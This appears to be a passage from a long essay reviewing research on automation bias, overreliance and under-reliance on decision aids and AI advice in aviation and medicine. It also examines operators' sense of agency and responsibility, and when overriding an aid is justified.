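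People can also be misled by advice from other people. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors advice that humans had written, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. The doctors were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary influence of a second opinion. This matters for claims that responsibility moves to a machine, because people normally still hold a doctor responsible for a treatment when the doctor has accepted a colleague's poor suggestion.

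Operators may also treat an aid as a colleague who is doing part of the job. In the 1999 experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints tended to follow wrong directives more often. The correlation, 0.66, was the highest in the study, though it comes from only 39 people. It is still suggestive, because a person can leave the monitoring to an aid even while doubting what it announces.

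The remaining explanation is about attention, and it allows for three kinds of commission error. An operator may check only some of the available information, check all of it but trust the machine more, or look directly at a contradictory reading without taking it in. In the third case, a record of the operator's eye movements would look like a proper check.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey combined automation bias and complacency in one model. Complacency is poor monitoring of a system that the operator assumes is working. In their account, operators who trust a system too much, perhaps unconsciously, give too little attention to other information. They may then miss a failure or follow a bad recommendation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis, and when it doesn't indicate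 how confident users should be in each case. Workload, time limits, individual differences and the way an organisation assigns accountability also affect how likely these errors are.

Divided attention does not fully explain automation bias. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people showed this bias when reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces, even without a competing task.

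Jovchevski and colleagues use the psychology to draw a moral distinction between weak and strong automation bias. The bias is weak when operators follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence, and strong when they know of contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. The strong form involves deference, which they consider troubling because it interferes with operators' autonomy and with their duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high.

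This helps to locate the fault, but the second half seems too severe as a general rule. The students in 1999 knew that their gauges were perfect, so it was irrational to see a conflict and follow the aid. A doctor has no perfect gauge, so deferring to a system with a better record may be reasonable, as in Rooksby's example of the air traffic controller.

Some operators who approve bad recommendations fit neither category because they had no real chance to check them. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli army during the Gaza war. Analysts reportedly approved many targets after only a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the resulting deaths cannot be attributed to automation bias to the extent that analysts lacked time to verify the targets. They class these cases as wrongful use of a decision-support system.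 Calling every such error a bias would blame the analyst when the fault may lie with whoever set the pace of work.

### What happened when radiologists received wrong suggestions

The cockpit experiments used aids that monitored gauges. Researchers have since studied systems that interpret evidence, which are harder to check. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

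| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with good suggestions. With bad ones, accuracy fell by 60 percentage points among the least experienced and 37 among the most experienced. Experience gave these radiologists some protection, whereas among the pilots in the 1998 study it was associated with more omission errors. These findings are compatible because a radiologist who has read thousands of scans has better grounds for rejecting a suggestion, but knowledge of past cases does not help a pilot notice an event that triggers no alert. Long experience of reliable alerts may also make the pilot less inclined to look.

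The table compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the difficult scans with no advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that when earlier software for marking suspicious areas on scans was wrong, it caused readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the unaided level, while correct ones raised it considerably. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees were more likely to agree with incorrect output, and that people defer more when output is hard to verify.

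*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding visual explanations, which might be expected to help doctors spot the system's errors, did not remove the effect.

The planted errors are a more serious obstacle to applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures to a hospital. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using such a tool. The total damage in the experiment is therefore much greater than a good product would cause. But doctors would not necessarily be better at resisting a good product's rarer errors. Frequent mistakes give people reason to be suspicious, so a radiologist who sees one bad suggestion in several hundred may be less prepared for it.

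### Trials with language models

The question has become more pressing because language models give advice in fluent prose on almost any case. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that confident language plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with task, interface and accountability.

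*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct test, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The study gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three assessors who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning.

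Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed recommendations also reduced the accuracy of doctors' first-choice diagnoses from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the whole loss fell on the other three, doctors lost about 28 points on each. Even that may understate the effect on doctors who read the advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group had good advice, so some of the difference probably reflects help the treatment group missed rather than harm from bad advice. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two.

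A follow-up trial suggests that doctors made errors partly because they could not tell which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately flawed. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues, but the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small.

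### Errors that nobody planted

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a system's own mistakes instead of planted errors. They built CORA, which searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited source supported it, and finally kept or changed their own answer.

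The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. As with the students in 1999, the aid brought an overall gain but also some errors that its users would not have made alone.

The cases most relevant to automation bias are the 48 decisions in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of these and abandoned it in 17 (35%). Chanda and colleagues regard this as selective reliance, since physicians who simply deferred to CORA would have abandoned nearly every correct answer.

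Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer for CORA's wrong one when they thought at least one cited source supported the wrong answer. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 cases in which they judged that no source supported it. The numbers are small, and the link may not be wholly causal, because a physician already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously.

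These physicians had formed their own view before examining the evidence the system offered. This is nothing like what Jovchevski and colleagues call the weak form of automation bias, and negligence seems the wrong word for it. It was also sensible to rely on a supporting citation, although careful physicians who did so would still sometimes be wrong. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of those where they did not.

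People deferred much less often in another recent experiment. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, their estimates moved from one side of a 25% threshold to the other to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but when reversals occurred, it seemed to make the experts' estimates less accurate.

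That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right or agreed with the expert, so it can't be compared directly with the dermatology study's 35%. The 23 spoiled answers in the dermatology study are about 3% of all decisions. The share of correct judgements that people give up when a system contradicts them is a better measure of how they treat advice. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know how many decisions it will spoil overall and how many it will correct. The pathology advice spoiled slightly more decisions than it corrected, while the dermatology advice corrected nearly five answers for each one it spoiled.

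### Good advice that people reject

Operators also reject correct advice. In 171 decisions, a dermatology physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician adopted the right answer in 110 of these and rejected it in 61 (36%), about the same rate at which physicians accepted bad advice over their own correct answer (35%). Because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong, rejecting good advice led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did.

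As early as 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described under-reliance, in which operators fail to use automation that is better than manual methods because they think it less reliable than it is. More recent researchers call a similar tendency algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may avoid it even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues observe that the literature on overtrust has rarely mentioned this. An experiment that gives people only wrong advice will not detect under-reliance.

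*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, half with a language model in addition to their usual resources and half without. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Working alone on the same cases, the model scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Some doctors may have seen good advice and rejected it. Others may have asked poor questions and never received good advice, which would reflect poor use of the tool rather than distrust of it.

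The dermatology study gives clearer evidence, because every physician saw CORA's answer. By the study's counts, CORA was right in about 87% of the decisions and the physicians were right in 82.6% with its help, so they would have scored higher by accepting its answer every time. But these were multiple-choice questions from existing medical question sets, which may have been in the underlying model's training data. On open-ended questions drawn from newly published case reports, CORA answered only 62% correctly when it ran on a model from the same family. The question formats differ too much for a strict comparison, but a physician who had learned from the first set to accept every answer could do badly on the second.

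## Do operators feel responsible, and what makes them check the advice?

In the 1999 experiment, the students who felt most strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong directives. Perhaps operators check advice more carefully when they feel responsible for the outcome. If so, designers and employers who weaken that feeling make errors more likely, which affects their share of the blame.

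### The moral buffer

Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2006 that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that comes between people and their actions and lets them distance themselves ethically from the results. A moral buffer makes it less clear who is acting. This may make it easier for people to suspend the self-criticism that would normally restrain them, even if the buffer doesn't make them want to do harm.

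Her main example is a missile that an operator can fire from over 1,000 miles away and redirect to a new target within minutes. Older versions required months of planning and could not change target after launch, so commanders had to deliberate. Cummings cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found virtually no cases of soldiers refusing to fire from a distance but a significant number in hand-to-hand combat. She also cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. By her account, 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and 70% when the victim was visible. (The 70% comes from a version in which participants had to hold the victim's hand on a shock plate. When the victim was merely in the same room, 60% refused.)

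Cummings also describes military mission-planning software that used a cheerful dog as its help feature. She worried that such a friendly image would help planners detach themselves from the deaths they were planning, though she acknowledged that someone might defend it as a way to reduce stress. She had no comparison with planners who used a plainer screen.

These examples mostly concern distance from the victim, which an artillery crew has even without computer advice. A doctor using APACHE, the intensive-care system, may be standing beside the patient. For that doctor, the relevant part of Cummings's argument is that people may come to see the computer as the decision-maker. She imagines hospital staff saying that it was the computer, not them, that chose to end life support. As evidence that people treat machines as agents, she cites pilots who ask "What is it doing?" about their flight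 automation, and interviews with 29 computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. But people can blame a computer without blaming themselves any less, so she also needs evidence about how operators see their own part.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Psychologists study a related feeling called the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people about it, but people may rationalise afterwards or give the answer that makes them look good. Many researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that people who pressed a key voluntarily and then heard a tone perceived the two events as closer together in time than they were. When the movement was involuntary, the interval seemed longer than it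 was. Researchers who use this measure treat a shorter estimate of the interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied the measure to a simulated flight. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised an aircraft on a set path. The aircraft had to change heading when another got in the way, and the researchers varied how much of this the system did.

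| Automation level | Who chose the heading | Who dialled it in | Who engaged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | System | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | System | System | Person |
| Full automation | System | System | System |

After the command took effect, the display took 0.75 to 2.25 seconds to show whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict, and participants estimated this delay. Their estimates grew longer with each increase in automation, and they also rated themselves as less of a cause of the manoeuvre.

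The "automatic decision" level is the closest to decision support. Participants at this level performed the same physical actions as under full operator control, but the system chose the heading. Their sense of agency was weaker by both measures, which suggests that giving up the choice can weaken it even when a person still carries out the action. However, their job was to carry out the suggested heading, not to judge whether it was right.

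The experiment was small, and automation did not significantly change the time estimates at the shortest delay. Each participant's estimates correlated strongly with their ratings (−0.84 on average), but each correlation was based on only four automation levels. Any two measures that change steadily with automation would correlate strongly, even if they measured different things. The participants also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, not whether they felt they should answer for it.

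Psychologists disagree about what intentional binding means. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* summarises research suggesting that it occurs whenever people perceive one event as causing another, whether or not anyone intended it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* adds that earlier comparisons with involuntary movements used flawed methods, and that when researchers did find an effect of intention, it was rather small. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, which reports a 2012 experiment, questions whether the effect depends on the brain predicting the result of a movement and suggests that controlling when an event happens might be enough to produce it.

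If binding reflects perceived causation, Berberian and colleagues' result still matters but shows less. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets the result as evidence that automation weakens the perceived causal link between an action and its effect. An operator who sees little connection between pressing a button and what follows may well feel less responsible, but the timing measure alone cannot show that.

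*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, a 2026 paper, argues that research on agency has concentrated on physical actions and their consequences, and so risks overlooking how people form decisions. AI advice influences people at that earlier stage. A doctor who has thought through a prescription and one who has merely accepted it may click the same button, but the difference in their thinking matters for responsibility.

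### When help leaves the feeling intact

Automation does not always weaken the sense of agency. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, describe a pointing task in which a computer ignored people's incorrect commands. Participants felt more in control with this help than when the computer carried out every command. Ueda and colleagues, who studied several levels of automation in continuous control, suggested that people feel more in control because help improves performance and they credit themselves with the improvement. Above about 90% automation, performance keeps improving but people can no longer believe that it is their doing.

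In their own experiment, Vantrepotte and colleagues analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials the participants chose the answer, and on others the computer imposed one. Their sense of agency, as measured by binding, was stronger when the computer displayed its confidence in its answer. It also varied with the system's reliability, but only when the confidence was visible. A confidence display might therefore help operators feel involved as well as see which advice to doubt. But participants could not refuse the computer's answers, so the result may not carry over to advice.

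People's feeling of agency can also differ from their considered judgement. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people give instructions that a computer carried out. Participants showed binding for the computer's immediate action but not for the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. The researchers recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on their responsibility instead of relying on instinct. That seems sensible for decision support too, although receiving advice is different from giving orders. Another 2026 paper, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, found that binding tracked the sense of agency in pairs of people but not when a person worked with a computer, which is another reason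 not to rely on timing alone.

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that asked people about their moral responsibility. In it, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility.

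Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and felt they had less knowledge and causal influence. The other three groups did not differ significantly. Participants could reject the single action but seldom did, probably because rejecting it would not have saved the drone. The single-action group also decided faster and more accurately, but narrowing the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

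No participant could have prevented the final crash, but those with several options felt more responsible for it. This suggests that felt responsibility depended on appearing to have a choice, whether or not that choice could have changed the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices" to preserve an operator's feeling of responsibility. Such an operator could feel guilty without deserving blame, which is the reverse of Cummings's worry.

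It is less clear whether participants shifted responsibility onto the AI. According to the abstract, their judgements of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six available actions. Their judgements of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

### Making people answer for their decisions

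If people neglect to check advice because they do not feel responsible, an employer might make them explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Cummings reports that participants in simulated flights who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. The researchers made people accountable for different aspects of the task, and found less automation bias among those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who asks people only to explain delays should not expect the same benefit.

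Cummings relates the result to work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people are less swayed by the information they see first when they are accountable for their judgments. Operators often see a recommendation before they have looked at anything else, and those who expect to explain their decision have a reason to look at other information too.

Professional pilots responded differently when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some of them in a 1998 simulator study. It had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. An earlier summary of research by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, reports the same pattern among students and commercial pilots.

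This comparison cannot show that feeling accountable made the pilots more careful, because the researchers did not assign that feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Pilots who had checked thoroughly and performed well may also have been more willing to call themselves accountable afterwards. The researchers made this comparison after the planned one showed no significant effect, which increases the risk that they picked out a chance pattern.

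The lack of a significant effect among pilots is also hard to interpret. Airline pilots already work under licences, recorded flights and company reviews, so a request to justify themselves in a simulator may have added little pressure. Students start with almost nothing at stake, so accountability has more room to change their behaviour. The study could also have missed a modest effect. Even so, it suggests that an airline should not expect much from merely telling its pilots they are accountable.

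*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports another student experiment, in which 52 participants did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. Accountability may have led them to check the less reliable aid's advice. Because the participants were students, the experiment does not settle whether accountability helps professionals.

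Accountability could also backfire if superiors question operators only when they override the advice. Operators would have a better reason to examine the evidence if superiors asked what they had checked, whether they followed the advice or overrode it.

### Training people to expect mistakes

Another approach is to teach operators how an aid can mislead them. Skitka's experiment with 144 students, which compared individuals with pairs, also compared three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they must. They told the third group that they must check and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

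| Training | Average number of wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told to check and taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

Explaining automation bias to students was the only training that helped. Students who received the explanation made about a third fewer commission errors than those told that they could check the directives, but they still followed more than two in five of the wrong ones. The explanation had no effect on omission errors.

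That difference makes sense if training mainly affects what people do when they receive advice. An operator who receives a directive knows what to check and when. If the aid misses an event, the operator gets no prompt, so they have to keep scanning the instruments while doing everything else. Explaining the danger to operators doesn't give them more attention for scanning.

Skitka's team also added the word "Verify" to every directive for half the students, which had no effect. A prompt that appears every time doesn't help people identify doubtful directives, and they may soon stop noticing it. Warnings that vary with the advice, like the traffic-light ratings in the later ChatGPT trial, seem more useful, although the ratings may explain only part of the improvement in the doctors' scores.

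Recent medical evidence suggests that automation bias largely persists even after substantial training. The doctors in Pakistan whose scores fell when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors had all received such training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes the results of attempts to reduce automation bias as limited or mixed, and notes that there are relatively few new studies.

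### Deciding before seeing the advice

Operators who form a view before seeing the advice can compare the two, and they are less likely to search only for evidence that supports the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI tool to read X-rays. Some saw the tool's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer first.

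Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Committing to an answer therefore seems to have made them more attached to it without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Surprisingly, the extra step did not increase the time they spent on the task, which makes the method easier to adopt. But if a tool is usually right, disagreeing with it more often could easily produce more errors overall.

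The dermatology physicians who used CORA also answered before seeing its advice, yet they gave up correct answers for its wrong ones at about the same rate as they rejected its correct ones. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study cannot show how much deciding first protected the physicians. It does show that people who have formed an independent view do not reliably know when to abandon it.

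Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of advice. People had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, ask to see it, or wait for it. The experiment, with 199 participants, compared these designs with ordinary AI recommendations and explanations, and with no AI.

The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary recommendations and explanations, but people rated the designs that reduced it most the worst. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who do not, so the people who most needed prompting may have gained the least. None of the designs required a written reason for accepting the advice. Requiring one might encourage more thought, but a busy operator could type the same few words every time.

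Whether operators have time to form their own judgment before seeing the advice depends on the work. A radiologist can often make a provisional diagnosis before opening the AI's report, and a judge can form a view before seeing a risk score. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory cannot first work out an independent solution, because the aircraft may be seconds from a collision and a forced delay would defeat the purpose of the warning.

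### Criticising a plan instead of proposing one

Even when people have time to think, an early recommendation can influence how they understand the problem. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) tested three versions of a flight-planning tool with 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots. An early suggestion from the computer affected how they assessed the situation, how they compared alternatives and which plan they chose. If the computer's plan is based on a misreading of the weather, a dispatcher who starts from that plan may therefore misread the weather in the same way.

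Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* raises a similar concern about newer systems. It describes research in which assistance that gave direct answers, instead of supporting deliberation, was associated with greater reliance over time. That reliance later made people worse at spotting even obvious errors. If so, a design that seems to work well at first could slowly weaken the checking that its safety depends on.

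A critiquing system lets the operator work first, then comments on possible mistakes or missing steps in the operator's plan. Guerlain and colleagues developed one for blood-bank technologists, who identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. In an evaluation published in 1999, technologists who received its criticism made fewer misdiagnoses than those who did not.

This arrangement keeps the operator practising the skill and makes it easier to see what the operator contributed. But it saves less work than a system that gives a finished answer, since the operator must still make a plan and then respond to the objections. In an emergency there may be no time for either. And because a critic intervenes only when it detects a problem, an operator may assume that a plan is sound if no objection appears. If the critic misses a dangerous mistake, the result is an omission error,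 the kind that training failed to reduce in Skitka's experiment.

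## When is an override justified, and how much does the human contribute?

Operators who check a system's advice will sometimes disagree with it and have to choose which judgement to act on. Their formal authority to decide doesn't make their judgement better than the system's. A simplified version of the engine-fire warning shows when an override makes sense.

### Working through a disagreement

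Suppose an engine is equally likely to be burning or healthy. The warning system is right 95% of the time, and the pilot, relying on gauges and a report from the cabin, is right 85% of the time. Each is as accurate about burning engines as about healthy ones. Their errors are independent, so the pilot is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong.

| | Pilot right | Pilot wrong |
|---|---|---|
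| System right | 80.75% of cases | 14.25% |
| System wrong | 4.25% | 0.75% |

The pilot and the system disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 18.5% of cases (14.25 + 4.25). The system is right in 77% of these disagreements (14.25 ÷ 18.5). A pilot who always follows the system is wrong in 5% of all cases, compared with 15% for one who overrides it at every disagreement and so always acts on their own judgement. The pilot's opinion is still useful, because when it matches the system's, the two are right 99% of the time. A disagreement is therefore a good reason to check further if there is time.

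If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the pilot should follow the system. Overriding is better only when wrongly following does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as wrongly overriding (14.25 ÷ 4.25).

Whether following or overriding the system risks the worse mistake depends on what the system has indicated. Suppose leaving a burning engine running is ten times as bad as shutting down a healthy one, and the pilot is equally accurate in both cases below. If the system warns of a fire and the pilot thinks the engine is healthy, overriding risks the worse mistake, so the pilot should follow the system. If the system gives no warning and the pilot thinks the engine is burning, following risks the worse mistake, and because ten is more than 3.4, the pilot should override.

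Real engine fires are rare, which changes the result again. If only 10% of engines were burning, a warning that the pilot's own check contradicted would be correct just 27% of the time, so overriding it would reduce errors. But if missing a fire is ten times as bad as shutting down a working engine, the pilot should still shut the engine down, even though the warning is probably false.

### What the operator knows that the system does not

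The pilot's errors and the system's may not be independent. Both might rely on the same faulty sensor, for example, and so make the same mistakes. If the pilot were wrong every time the system was, they would disagree in only 10% of cases, and the system would be right in all of them. If they were never wrong together, the system would still be right in 75% of disagreements. When a fire is as likely as not and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, no pattern of shared errors would make it worthwhile to override every time. The pilot needs some way to tell which disagreements justify an override.

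Suppose that on one flight in five, a crew member can see the engine clearly, and the pilot's judgement is then 99% accurate. On other flights it is 81.5% accurate, so the average is still 85%. When a crew member can see the engine and the pilot disagrees with the system, the pilot is right 84% of the time. A pilot who overrides only in these cases does so on only about 1% of flights and is wrong on 4.2% of all flights, less often than the system alone.

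Whether an override is justified depends on how accurate the operator is in that kind of case, not on average. A junior doctor can be right to override an excellent system because the patient has just mentioned an allergy that is missing from the records, while a senior specialist with only a hunch may not be. Users in van den Hoven's "epistemic niche" have no independent grounds for dissent, so their overrides can hardly ever be justified.

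The dermatology trial of CORA gives a rough idea of how well professionals choose when to override. When only one of the two answers, the physician's first answer or CORA's, was right, it was CORA's 78% of the time, close to the figure in the engine example. When physicians rejected CORA's answer, they were right 34% of the time, compared with about 22% if they had picked which answers to reject at random. They had some ability to recognise CORA's errors, but most of their overrides were mistaken.

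A justified override can still turn out badly. A pilot who trusts a crew member's clear view of the engine over the system will be wrong in about one in six of those disagreements. A bad result alone therefore does not show that the pilot chose badly, though courts have their own standards of care.

### Measuring the human share

If operators should usually follow a good system, they may contribute little to the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a way to measure that contribution in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain action has an entropy of 0. In general, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action.

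Douer and Meyer define the human's comparative causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action finally taken, and the Y terms cover everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once all the Y terms are known, which the model attributes to the human. In the simplest kind of decision support, the system gives one piece of advice, A, and the operator determines the action, so the formula becomes H(Z|A)/H(Z). The result is 0 if the advice determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the advice.

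Suppose a system recommends treatment for half of all patients, and a doctor departs from its advice at random in 10% of cases. The doctor still treats half the patients, so the uncertainty about the doctor's decision, H(Z), is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits, so the doctor's share is 0.47. If the doctor departs from the advice in only 1% of cases, the share is 0.08. The share therefore differs from the percentage of decisions that the doctor changes.

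Douer and Meyer predict the operator's share by assuming a rational operator who knows how good the system is and combines its output with separate evidence. They describe the operator and the system by their sensitivity, which is how well each can distinguish a real target from something that resembles one. The operator's share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when the system is more than three times as sensitive. The operator keeps 40–60% if both are equally good, and 60–80% if both are equally poor, because poor advice adds little to the operator's own judgement.

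The operator's share also depends on how closely their priorities match the system's. Suppose a hospital's system flags anything remotely suspicious, while the doctors worry more about unnecessary surgery. The doctors have reason to discount its alerts even if it distinguishes healthy from diseased tissue better than they do. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the system is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is less than 10% when their priorities match, but rises to 40–50% when their thresholds are very different.

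Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies possible targets. In some versions a person must approve each attack, and in others the attack goes ahead unless a person stops it. The human share is the same in both, leaving aside time pressure. They conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" does not ensure that the human makes a real difference. The model assumes that the system and its user do not change over time, which is unrealistic if users are still learning or losing skill. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) demonstrates the model and presents its analysis as an initial step and a proof of concept.

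### What people contributed, and what they felt they contributed

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model's predictions on students who played factory inspectors. The students saw items as rectangles of different lengths and had to reject the defective ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how the system classified each item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

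In the first experiment, the researchers made the lengths easier to tell apart for half of the 60 students. Each student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69%. In the second experiment, 30 students all did the harder task with two highly sensitive systems. One of these systems flagged almost every defective item but also 65% of the good ones. The students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

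| Student's sensitivity | System | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low sensitivity | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High sensitivity | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low sensitivity | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High sensitivity | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | High sensitivity | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | High sensitivity, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

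Across the six conditions, the calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98, so the model predicted which conditions would produce larger shares. But in both experiments, students who were weak inspectors using a good system contributed more than three times as much as the model predicted.

The extra contribution made the students' results worse. Given the good system's accuracy, a weak inspector should have overridden it only when the rectangle's length favoured the opposite verdict by about seven to one. The students' average cutoffs imply that they overrode it at less than three to one. They would have done better by following the light every time. They had noticed that the system was good, but Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability relative to it. With the cautious system, they were roughly right to discount the red light, which was correct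 only about half the time. But they also overrode the green light too readily, although it was correct 99% of the time.

This is under-reliance, the opposite of automation bias. Unlike the students in the 1999 flight simulation, the inspectors could give the evidence their full attention. They also learned after each decision whether they had been right.

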